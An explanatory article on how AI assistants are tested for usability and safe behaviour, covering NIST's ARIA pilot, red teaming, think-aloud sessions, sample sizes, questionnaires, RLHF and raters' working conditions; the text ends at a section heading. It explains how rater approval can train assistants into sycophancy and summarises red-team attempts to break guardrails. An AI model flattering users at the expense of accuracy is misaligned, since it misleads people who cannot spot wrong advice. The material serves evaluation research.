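# How people test and rate AI assistants for usability and safe behaviour

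## What is measured when people test an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which is software that developers train on a huge body of text until it can continue almost any piece of writing plausibly. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude are familiar examples of AI assistants. The companies that make them test them on people before and after release, and universities, hospitals and government institutes run their own tests. Most of this testing concerns usability, meaning roughly whether people get what they wanted, or safety behaviour, meaning what the assistant does when a reply could hurt someone. Companies use the results to redesign the interface, train the model further and decide what to release.

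### Usability and safety behaviour

The International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, second edition, 2018) gives the standard definition of usability as the extent to which particular users can use a system to reach particular goals, in a particular setting, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach the goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort, money or materials they use to get the result. Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations.

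Under this definition, usability is an outcome of use, not a fixed property of the product. The same assistant can work very well for a pharmacist at her desk and rather badly for her patient on a phone, so a claim that an assistant is usable is incomplete unless it specifies the users, their goals and the setting. ISO treats avoidance of harm as a separate outcome. Harm covers bad consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment, whether they affect the user or anyone else. People can therefore use a product quickly, successfully and with pleasure, and still be harmed by it.

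Safety behaviour is how an assistant acts when a reply could cause harm. It may refuse, warn, correct a mistake, admit doubt or send the user to someone who can help. Two everyday examples come from *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), a plan for a testing programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the first, a person with a food allergy asks for recipes, and the assistant either leaves the allergen out or includes it. In the second, a traveller believes that the Statue of Liberty is in New Jersey, and the assistant either corrects this to New York or plans the trip around the error. The plan also has testers try to make the assistant withhold harmless information, and counts it as a failure if they succeed.

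Even an assistant that does its job well needs separate testing for risk. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that accurate performance does not necessarily go with lower risk, since a system can excel at its intended function and still contribute to harm. For example, a meal planner could suggest excellent recipes but include peanuts in one for a user who is allergic to them.

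### Users, raters, red teamers and experts

A user needs the answer and bears its consequences. A rater judges the reply, usually by a written guide, and often has no need for the answer. A red teamer tries to make the assistant break its rules. An expert reviewer is a rater with the training to notice errors such as a wrong dose. The ARIA pilot separates these roles. Field testers use the assistant roughly as they normally would, red teamers attack it, and trained assessors then review the transcripts.

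Published studies do not always clearly separate users from raters. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked members of the public to score answers to medical questions that strangers had posted online. The participants resembled patients in what they knew, but they were raters, and the answers did not affect their own lives.

Researchers use "expert" for at least three skills. The most important for safety is trained knowledge of the subject of the conversation, which a novice lacks. The second is skill in using AI, such as knowing how to phrase a request and when to push back. The third is skill in interface design, such as predicting where people will get stuck on a screen. A software engineer who talks to an assistant all day can still be a novice about blood-pressure tablets, and a cardiologist may never have used an assistant.

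The ARIA pilot records each field tester's earlier experience with AI, presumably for this reason. That experience may matter less than expected. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people, 45% of whom had already asked a chatbot for medical advice. They found no significant link between trust in the advice participants were shown and either that earlier experience or self-rated confidence with health information.

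### Four kinds of evidence

One real question in the study by Shekar and colleagues came from someone who asked physicians on the website HealthTap whether medical marijuana, high in cannabidiol and low in THC, interacts badly with lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide (both blood-pressure drugs) and with a pacemaker that "performs" 87% of an elderly person's heartbeats. The doctor's reply is clumsy to read, but it explains that pacemakers do not perform heartbeats, they only prompt the heart with small shocks, and that no clinical trial data exist on the combination. The language model's reply reads more smoothly but does not correct the mistake about the pacemaker. It describes the research as limited, warns that marijuana can interact with medicines and devices, and recommends asking a healthcare provider.

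Which reply is better depends on what is measured. What people achieve is the evidence closest to the purpose of testing, such as whether the person asking makes a safe decision, for example by talking to a pharmacist before the first dose of a medicine. This evidence is also the hardest to collect, because a researcher has to watch people, follow them up, or give them a task with a known right outcome.

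Asking people afterwards is much cheaper. A questionnaire can cover whether they were satisfied, whether they trusted the reply and whether they would act on it, but their answers can differ from what they do. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in healthcare, gave some patients access to a chatbot. These patients said they were less likely to follow their physician's recommendations, but the researchers observed no material difference in whether they did. Physicians found them better prepared, yet 83.3% of them were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of the other patients. The paper suggests that their satisfaction may have been lower partly because they came with expectations that the visit did not fully meet.

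Testers and companies also measure what people choose. In a pairwise comparison, a tester shows people two replies side by side and asks which is better. A company can count thumbs-up clicks and return visits, or run an A/B test, in which it randomly gives users one of two versions and compares what they do. All of these, like a favourable rating, are forms of approval, or signs that people like a reply. Companies can collect huge numbers of choices at almost no cost, but the choices don't include people's reasons. For example, someone who prefers the model's reply about marijuana to the doctor's may have weighed the pharmacology or may just dislike bad grammar.

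Experts can judge replies that the person asking lacks the knowledge to assess. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists scored replies to 76 drug questions from the Thai public. They used a rubric (a written list of criteria) to mark correctness, completeness and risk separately, and gave a reply zero for risk if following it could plausibly lead to, for instance, a hospital stay or delayed treatment.

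Scoring each quality separately is worthwhile because a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, tested the June 2024 versions of Copilot and Gemini on patients' questions about cancer drugs, including drug interactions. Accuracy averaged 93% for Copilot and 98% for Gemini, but their replies contained only 60% and 69% of the relevant information, respectively, and Copilot's required college-level reading. Averages can also hide dangerous replies. In *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy*, an old model got the top median score for both accuracy and safety, but 9% of its replies had critical safety omissions.

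Even so, the expert's standard needs checking. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked for major or contraindicated interactions only. It produced 726 alerts. The reference tool, a commercial interaction checker, listed no interaction at all for 349 of them. Much of this is probably over-warning, but the researchers do not treat the checker as a gold standard.

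The four kinds of evidence can conflict even for a single conversation. Suppose an assistant had told the HealthTap asker, in two warm sentences, that low-THC products are fine with blood-pressure tablets. The asker reports being very satisfied and prefers this reply to a more hesitant one shown next to it. A pharmacist marks the warm reply as unsupported and risky. The asker later happens to mention the plan at the pharmacy counter, gets proper advice and comes to no harm.

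MIND, the psychiatry assistant in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), generally could not answer questions about drug interactions. Its evaluators thought it appropriate to leave these questions to a clinician because the right answer depends so much on the patient. A reviewer may count this as good safety behaviour, even though the user still has no answer.

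### How judgements reach the model and the interface

Human judgements change the model itself through a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its basic form it goes like this:

1. The assistant produces two or more replies to the same request, and a rater picks the better one or scores each.
2. The developer uses many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly a rater would rate a reply that no rater has seen. Its output is a single number. In the usual set-up, equal numbers for two replies mean a predicted coin-toss between them, a gap of one means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a gap of two about 88%.
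3. The assistant produces fresh replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since otherwise training can home in on odd text that scores well and helps nobody.

A reward model trained on a modest number of human judgements can shape millions of replies that no one rated. However, this process does not compare replies with the facts unless the raters did so. If they liked a reply because it was agreeable, the reward model will predict that they like agreeable replies, and training will make the assistant produce more of them.

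This is one route to sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. If the HealthTap asker had added "my neighbour takes both and he's fine, so it's safe, right?", a sycophantic assistant would have said yes. Being kind doesn't count as sycophancy, nor does agreeing with a user who is right, so a tester has to know the right answer before calling a reply sycophantic.

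Teams improve the interface by a simpler method, which designers of ordinary software have used for decades. A researcher watches people carry out tasks and notes where they go wrong, then the team changes the screen and tests it again. If several people ask about a drug interaction without mentioning their other medicines, the designer might add a box for listing them, and the researcher can check in the next test whether anyone fills it in.

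The retest is necessary because features that look sensible can fail to work as intended. When Sametinger and colleagues ran their tests, Gemini offered a double-check button that coloured statements green where a web search found similar content, and orange where it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Of the statements the researchers could check, 981 of the 985 green ones and all 185 orange ones were true. A patient who took orange to mean "probably false" would have rejected true information. Similarly, Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

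### What makes an assistant harder to test than ordinary software

An AI assistant usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same question can bring different replies, and testers learn little from a single try. Sametinger and colleagues therefore asked every question three times. Gemini refused 9 of 240 requests, and it refused four questions on some tries but answered them on others, even though the questions were worded the same way each time. Pornwattanakavee and colleagues saw much steadier behaviour when they repeated 19 of their questions after 1, 7 and 14 days. The scores barely changed, and wrong answers stayed wrong. Variation evidently depends on the product and on what one counts as a change. Companies also update their models, sometimes without telling anyone. Ceylan and colleagues set the randomness to its minimum and still could not confirm that they had tested the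 same internal version throughout.

The tasks are open-ended as well. A tester can list nearly everything a customer might do on a booking site, but an assistant's users write their own requests, decide what to mention and may change the subject halfway. The ARIA pilot therefore uses a few fixed scenarios and specifies which outcomes each one permits and prohibits. One scenario asks the assistant to discuss a television series without spoilers, as a harmless stand-in for protecting private information. Fixed scenarios make results comparable, but it is an open question how well an assistant's handling of spoilers predicts its handling of medical records.

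The difference that matters most for everything else is that the user often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. When a booking fails, the customer finds out. A false statement about a drug looks just like a true one. In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that a piece of inaccurate medical advice was accurate, with the worst result for a headache with disturbed vision. People were far from blind to the difference: accurate advice won agreement from 62% to 87%, and trust in it was about two points higher on a seven-point scale. (The researchers labelled the advice accurate or inaccurate themselves, without a clinician's check, and the situations were hypothetical.)

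Shekar and colleagues got a bleaker result with an older model. Their lay raters scored AI replies that physicians had judged to be of low accuracy about as highly as replies from doctors, and reported a strong tendency to follow them. Satisfaction scores from such people do measure satisfaction, but they cannot replace a check of the facts. The ARIA pilot therefore assesses each conversation twice. The field tester reports whether the travel information seemed factual, a trained assessor marks whether it was, and the programme records the gap between them as a separate measure.

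## How is a staged user test run, and how many people does it need?

A developer seldom learns everything it needs from one study, so teams usually run a series of tests that starts with a few colleagues and ends with a small share of the public. They fix the problems they find at each stage before paying for the next. This order limits cost and risk. Three experts can spot a missing login in an afternoon, before the team spends money on a test with 300 volunteers or exposes customers to the problem.

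### Expert review and staff red teaming

In an expert review, a few specialists try the assistant on typical tasks and mark it against a checklist. *Towards an LLM-based Intelligent Assistant for Industry 5.0* (Figliè, Turchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of an early chatbot, built on GPT-4, that answers questions about factory machines. The three reviewers were an academic in human-computer interaction, an academic who also knew industry, and an industrial expert. They noticed that the chatbot did not show where its figures came from, wrote too much, and let any user see any information because it had no login.

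These findings are useful before customers see the product, but reviewers can only predict how users will react, and their predictions sometimes conflict. The three reviewers disagreed about whether the chatbot answered fast enough, with judgments ranging from acceptable to unacceptable. Only its users can settle that, and the team planned to test it with customers after making changes. Interface experts can also miss a wrong drug dose as easily as anyone else, so a health assistant needs reviewers with medical training too.

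Colleagues can try to make an assistant fail as well as review it. The research organisation NORC did this with THIA, its assistant for people who care for older adults. Before study participants used THIA, five employees from outside the project team tested it with 28 prompts, according to NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026). The prompts covered safety, reliability, and whether people of different backgrounds got equally good replies. The employees scored each reply as appropriate, borderline or a failure.

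THIA consistently declined to diagnose or to advise on medicines, and the testers found no invented facts. But they found that it repeated a user's name after the user disclosed a crisis, that it did little to tailor replies to people's circumstances, and that some source labels were unreadable strings of characters. NORC added a filter for personal information, trained the model on more material and reformatted the citations. It does not report rerunning the 28 prompts after these changes. That would have been worth doing because extra training can change replies that were fine before.

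NORC calls the testers independent, though they worked for the organisation that built the assistant. Some of them played lay users, which is a reasonable, cheap substitute for recruiting real ones. But someone who has been up all night with a confused parent may well type something none of the five testers thought of.

### Wizard of Oz: a hidden human plays the assistant

A team can test an assistant before the software exists. In a Wizard of Oz study, participants exchange messages with what looks like a program, while a hidden person writes the replies. The name comes from the story, in which the wizard turns out to be a man behind a curtain.

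In *From Chaos to Innovation*, Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested a family wellness assistant called Nova this way. Nine families used it in a group chat for four weeks, with a one-hour session each week and messages in between. Three researchers produced every reply. One entered the family's request into ChatGPT or Gemini, another edited the result, and the third adapted it to what the family had said before and posted it as Nova. Each reply took about a minute, so the researchers asked families to be patient with a slow prototype.

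The most useful finding was that the conversations were untidy. In 20 minutes, one couple went from looking for a new home to holiday activities to potty training, with both parents typing at once. An interface built for one person and one topic did not work for this. The company's engineers then came up with a way to sort a chat into topics automatically. The researchers showed the same families a rough version filled with the families' own topics, and they were visibly relieved.

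The researchers also compared two ways of bringing in a human helper. Eight of the nine families never asked for one unprompted, but families accepted seven of Nova's nine offers. A designer who only counted clicks on a "talk to a person" button might have concluded that nobody wanted human help.

A Wizard of Oz study cannot show how the real model fails, because people vet every reply before sending it. In the Nova study, scheduling conflicts forced the team to swap the hidden humans in week four, and some participants noticed the change in style and were concerned. Families also reported progress towards their wellness goals, but they had human coaches and weekly self-assessments as well as Nova, and there was no comparison group. All the families had household incomes above $125,000, so poorer families might have wanted something quite different.

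### Think-aloud sessions with novices

Once a working version exists, the team can watch novices use it. In a think-aloud session, one person at a time does a task and says whatever they are thinking, while a researcher watches and mostly keeps quiet. The researcher may say "keep talking" but should not help, because the session is meant to show where people get stuck.

Task cards for testing an assistant work better when they describe a situation and let participants word the question themselves. If the card reads "ask whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril", participants will copy it out, and the researcher learns nothing about how people phrase such questions. The card could instead say that a father takes two kinds of tablet, has a sore knee and has found some painkillers in a drawer. The researcher can then see whether participants mention both tablets, read as far as the warning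 in the reply and open its source. Participants' spoken thoughts help explain what they do. For example, someone may skip the warning because every reply so far has ended with one.

These sessions can reveal a problem and why it happens, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Timings are unreliable because talking slows people down. Participants also know that the father with the sore knee is made up, so they may take less care than they would at home, or they may take more because someone is watching.

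### Small pilots and the five-user rule

Teams often run such sessions in small rounds, with about five people in each, and change the product between rounds. The number comes from a model that Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer published in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993). Suppose that a problem affects a share *p* of users. One participant then misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* participants all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore:

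1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Across the projects they studied, the average problem affected about 31% of users. Five people reveal a problem of that size with a probability of 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. Rarer problems need many more people:

| Share of users affected | Chance that five people reveal it | People needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 7 |
| 10% | 41% | 22 |
| 5% | 23% | 45 |
| 1% | 5% | 230 |

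The rule is still in use. Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues (2026), in *It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree*, filmed five users for each of three products and justified that number as a balance of cost and benefit. The rule makes sense for a small budget. Testing 15 people in three rounds of five will usually do more good than testing all 15 in one round, because the later rounds show whether the fixes worked and whether they caused new problems.

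However, people often quote the rule as "five users find 85% of the problems", which is much too strong. There can be a lot of variation behind an average of 31%. If half of a product's problems affect 57% of users and the other half affect 5%, the average is still 31%. But five people will find nearly all of the common problems and only 23% of the rare ones, which matter more in a safety test. Overall, they will find about 61%.

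How many problems a test finds also depends on who happens to take part. In *Beyond the Five-User Assumption* (2003), Laura Faulkner tested one program with 60 people and drew random groups of five from them. The groups found about 85% of the problems on average, but one found only 55%. With groups of 20, even the worst group found 95%.

The formula also holds only if the researcher notices every problem that occurs. Kuang and colleagues had 12 usability evaluators watch recordings of users. Without AI help, an evaluator listed 5.5 problems per recording on average, while the four who watched the same recording listed 8.6 different problems between them. If an observer notices only two-thirds of the problems that occur, a problem that affects 31% of users is noticed in about 21% of sessions, and the chance of finding it with five users drops from 84% to 69%.

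Small samples are also harder to justify for AI assistants. Johnson and colleagues point out that small samples worked because ordinary products behave the same way each time. When an assistant's replies vary, a session samples the assistant's behaviour as well as the person's. A team can partly make up for this by having each participant repeat a task or by running the same prompts many times, but neither adds more participants. If pharmacists and patients will both use the assistant, the team will learn very little about the patients from testing five pharmacists.

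### First impressions and later ones

A single session also can't show whether people judge an assistant differently once they have used it for a while, however many people take part. Kuang and colleagues followed their 12 evaluators (eight professionals and four graduate students) through five sessions over three weeks. In each session, the evaluators analysed one video alone, one with a weaker assistant and one with a stronger assistant. Both assistants ran on GPT-4, with different instructions, and suggested usability problems as the video played. The stronger one found 76% of the real problems and the weaker one 54%. Nobody told the evaluators that the two differed.

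In the first session, the evaluators rated the two assistants' expertise almost equally. From the second session on, their ratings of the weaker one fell. Most studies stop after one session, and a team that had done so here would have concluded that users can't tell a good assistant from a mediocre one.

Evaluators' trust also changed, starting high, dropping in the second session as they began to notice mistakes, and recovering from the third. They ignored 8% of the suggestions in the first session and about 16% in the second. The recovery may have been justified, since by then they knew what to expect, but they were also checking less. By the last session, about two-thirds of them were dealing with suggestions as they appeared, almost without pausing the video, and one said she no longer double-checked the stronger assistant. That assistant still missed about a quarter of the problems,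 and 7% of its suggestions were wrong.

Twelve people is a small group, and they were specialists doing paid work, but the result is still a good reason to bring at least some participants back. Families using Nova also needed about two weeks to learn what it could do before they began to joke with it and ask it questions about itself.

### The larger measured test

After the small rounds, the team stops changing the product and recruits enough people to estimate how often users succeed. It decides on the tasks, the right answers and the main outcome in advance. If half of 20 participants succeed, the true success rate could easily be 22 percentage points higher or lower. The margin is about 10 points with 100 participants and about five with 400.

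Comparing two versions takes even more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 70% to 80%, a team needs about 290 people for each version. Testing five users per version would give almost no evidence about which is better, even if the difference seemed clear during the sessions.

Most measured tests end with a questionnaire, and the best known is the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in 1986. Participants answer ten statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as finding the system easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as finding it needlessly complex. Scoring goes as follows:

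1. For each favourable statement, subtract 1 from the answer.
2. For each unfavourable statement, subtract the answer from 5.
3. Add up the ten results, each of which lies between 0 and 4, and multiply the total by 2.5.

The score runs from 0 to 100, but it isn't a percentage. Someone who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gets 3 points for each of the ten statements, and the total of 30 is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score of 75.

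None of the ten statements covers whether the assistant's answers were true, and one of the favourable statements is about feeling confident while using the system. If a user rates that statement 5 instead of 3 because the assistant sounds authoritative, the score they give it rises by five points, even if its answers are wrong.

Figliè and colleagues instead chose the Chatbot Usability Scale, a questionnaire made for chatbots that also covers information quality, privacy and response time. This is an improvement, but users still judge the information themselves, so the team also needs to check accuracy separately and, ideally, measure whether people trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones.

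### Limited release and rare harms

In a limited release, the developer gives the assistant to a small share of its real users and monitors the results, ready to withdraw it. OpenAI and other large companies run their own checks before this step. During the release, people ask their own questions when they choose, and the developer can run an A/B test or follow the same users for months. NORC plans to review transcripts periodically, routinely check the sources its assistant cites, and do more red teaming as it extends the assistant to new uses.

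The developer's logs contain the assistant's wrong advice but usually not what the user did with it, and a user who believed the advice has no reason to complain.

When a harm is rare, a team may review *n* conversations and find no failures even though the true failure rate is above zero. If the failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

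A test of 300 conversations with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 conversations with no failures, and at that rate a service with a million conversations a day could still produce 100 failures daily. If the reviewers find one failure, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of conversations reviewed.

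The conversations must be independent. Three hundred conversations with ten people provide much less evidence than 300 with 300 people, because each person tends to ask similar things in similar ways. The conversations must also resemble those the developer cares about. NORC's testers recorded no failures on prompts about clinical limits or crises. Even if all 28 of their prompts had been of this kind, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 11%, and it would apply only to prompts like the ones they chose. Simulated users can supply thousands of useful conversations if they behave enough like people.

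### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST combined several of these methods in its ARIA 0.1 pilot. Schwartz and colleagues explain why in the programme's design document. A harmful output does damage only after someone comes across it, makes sense of it and acts on it, and a benchmark made of stored questions covers only the output.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios. TV Spoilers represents private or dangerous information, Meal Planner represents the risks of personalised content, such as harmful bias, and Pathfinder, a trip-planning task, represents confident false statements.

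Every application went through red teaming, field testing and model testing. Schwartz and colleagues included model testing in the pilot's evaluation plan to confirm that an application does what its makers claim.

According to the test materials that NIST (2025) published with the pilot report, model testers used short scripts, with three prompts for the television scenario, eight for meals and five for travel. One prompt was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Red teamers received instructions to break the assistant's guardrails, for example by getting it to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers first chatted about anything they liked, then used the assistant for each scenario until they felt they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire.

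Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues from the three kinds of test. The most important question was whether the assistant had violated a guardrail. Before calibration, annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide in another 111 cases. They gave no judgement in 223 more because of their answer to an earlier question. After calibration, NIST counts 49 yes answers, 218 no answers and none undecided. As a share of all yes and no answers, yes answers fell from 29% to 18%.

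During calibration, annotators generally compare their judgements and agree on how to read the guide, so some of the fall probably reflects a stricter idea of what counts as a violation. But there are far fewer calibrated judgements, and a different mix of dialogues could also have lowered the share. Either way, the raw figure is weak evidence of how often these assistants fail.

The pilot also allows a direct comparison between the people who used an assistant and the annotators who read the transcripts. NIST published detailed scores for three example applications. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain that the scores draw on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions, and run from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for more risk. These are the field-test results, which make sense only when read along a row:

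| Application and task | Overall: annotators | Overall: field testers | Guardrail violated: annotators | Unwanted content seen: field testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 3.06 | 1.67 | 3.42 | 3.33 |
| B, television without spoilers | 3.58 | 5.00 | 3.26 | 0.00 |
| C, meal planning | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.50 | 3.33 |

Field testers rated the travel and meal planners more favourably than annotators did, but rated the television assistant less favourably. They gave it middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying, yet strongly denied that it had revealed spoilers, while annotators recorded guardrail violations. There are at least two possible explanations. A person who has not seen the later episodes may not recognise a spoiler, or the assistant may have withheld permitted information, which annotators count as a violation and users would experience as an incomplete answer.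 The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Field testers were happier with the meal planner overall than annotators were, but slightly more likely to report a conflict with their diet or preferences. Perhaps they knew better than an outsider what they could eat.

NIST also gives each application a single risk score, which is the highest of its three test scores. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from model testing, although it scored only 2.80 in the field test. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators caught, that this model may perform poorly on scripted single prompts, or that the scripts may not resemble how people plan meals. They add that the high figures come from small samples.

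NIST warns against ranking the three applications by their combined scores (2.88 for travel, 4.29 for television and 6.30 for meals), because each application did a different task. The scores also come without any estimate of uncertainty, so even two applications with the same task would be hard to rank.

A pilot of this size also couldn't reveal much about rare harms. Even if all 19 field testers had used the same application and none had met a particular harm, that harm could still affect up to about 15% of users. Under the draft plan, later rounds may involve several thousand field testers. If none of 3,000 testers met the harm, that upper limit would fall to 0.1%.

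## How do raters' judgements become a score, and how far do raters agree?

NIST's annotators answered a yes-or-no question about each dialogue. Other testers ask raters for a mark on a scale, a choice between two replies or a score against a list of criteria. Raters tend to make a different kind of mistake with each format, and no later calculation removes it completely.

### Four ways to ask for a judgement

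In a single rating, the rater gives one reply a mark on a scale. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to rate replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. A slider records how much better one reply is than another, which a simple choice does not. But people use scales differently, and two people who like a reply equally may give it 70 and 90. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a slider takes more thought than picking a winner, which makes each person's marks noisier.

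Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of some raters marking more generously than others, since each rater only has to say which reply is better. However, the result doesn't show how good either reply was. Choosing the less dangerous of two dangerous answers produces the same record as choosing the better of two excellent ones. Raters may also judge by whichever difference is easiest to see, such as length. Kirk and colleagues told the models in their study to keep replies to 50 words, partly for this reason.

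A rubric splits the judgement into parts, so a tester can see where a reply lost marks. But raters can only mark what the rubric's author thought of, and averaging the marks can hide a serious fault. Suppose a reply about blood-pressure tablets gets 5 out of 5 for clarity, tone, completeness and structure, but 1 for safety because the dose is wrong. The reply still averages 4.2. A rubric for medical advice therefore needs a rule that any reply that fails on safety fails overall.

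AI companies have spent billions of dollars on having professionals write rubrics that describe what good work in their field looks like, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Rubrics are useful for work such as financial analysis, which a computer can't test the way it can check whether a piece of code runs. On one project, several hundred people spent hours on each task, making up a question that a user might ask, writing an ideal answer, and then listing the criteria that made it ideal.

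In a yes/no rule check, the rater decides whether a reply breaks a stated rule. This is the most objective format for clear cases, but less so for borderline ones, which raters must still mark yes or no. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety test in 13 language settings, gave raters an item and the relevant rule and asked whether the item broke it. Their answers matched the dataset's labels for 88.1% of plain requests, but for only 72.6% of replies that the researchers had written to be borderline.

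Long checklists also produce false alarms. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered yes to any of them. If a rater accidentally ticked yes on 2% of questions, independently, a safe conversation would be counted as unsafe 28% of the time (1 − 0.98^16). Real slips are probably less independent, but they would still make some safe conversations count as unsafe.

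Some replies fit more than one category, for example when an assistant refuses a request and then answers half of it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) sorted replies into six kinds of behaviour and gave its human rater a priority rule for mixed ones. The rater and an automated pipeline still chose the same category for only 72 of 105 replies, and the paper attributes part of the gap to how the rubric treats mixed cases. With a different priority rule, the same replies would have received a different score.

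### Who the raters are and how they work

Academic studies often recruit raters online. Kirk and colleagues used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. *BabelSafe* accepted only people whose first or main language matched the text and whose earlier work had high approval rates.

AI companies often hire through intermediaries. 凤凰网 follows a writer it calls Katya, who applied to Mercor, a firm that sells training data and claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. An AI called Melvin interviewed her, and to start work she had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes similar interviews in which software analyses what candidates say as well as their pacing, words per minute and "ums", though it is unclear whether fluent speakers are better at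 spotting an error such as a wrong dose.

Raters' instructions also differ widely. Kirk and colleagues gave no definition of a good reply because they wanted people's own views. Companies usually want raters to apply the company's standard. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) describes leaked documents from a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors summarise what the user was trying to do, then critique several replies and rate them from one to seven. The material steers them towards replies that are less sycophantic, use fewer emojis and contain less "AI-speak". A high score on this project is therefore evidence that a reply fits OpenAI's guide, but the user might have chosen a different reply.

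Good preparation for raters includes practice on replies that don't count towards the results. The rater in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* had definitions and examples, and worked through 30 practice replies before the scored sessions. Aroyo and colleagues instead checked their raters afterwards and removed 19 of 123, for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Such checks catch people who aren't reading, but they can also catch a fast reader or someone who sincerely thinks all the conversations are fine.

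Pay varies widely. A journalist who rated chats for the platform Outlier told Nieman Lab that most projects averaged $17 to $20 an hour, while the advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered at least $45. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a count of advertised rates for US residents by the job board AITraining.jobs, found on 4 December 2026 that the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the highest rate was $300 an hour and the lowest was $24. These are advertised rates, which may differ from what workers receive. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported that outsourced workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour helping to build a filter for toxic text in ChatGPT's early days.

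Many raters also work under tight time limits. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces part of a newspaper report on people who rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and described panic attacks. Google says GlobalLogic is responsible for its employees' working conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*. A worker told bianet that a client sharply cut the time allowed per task and that she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unpaid training time and unclear evaluation metrics among US data workers' complaints.

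These accounts come from people who were willing to talk to a journalist or a union, so they may not be typical, and none of them measures whether hurried raters judge worse. Hurried raters probably do, at least on facts, because checking whether two medicines interact takes several minutes, while noticing that a reply is neatly organised takes seconds.

Some raters use AI to do their work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI contractors have lost their jobs for this. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* adds details from the same investigation. Some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, and one worker said colleagues used AI "all the time". Auditors are not allowed to use detection software, because the guidelines call it unreliable, so they look for signs such as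 repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. Mercor said that its contracts prohibit AI use and that it removes anyone it catches.

Another contractor, who had worked for several firms, admitted choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst. Nobody knows how common this is, but its effect on a score can be calculated.

### From choices to a score

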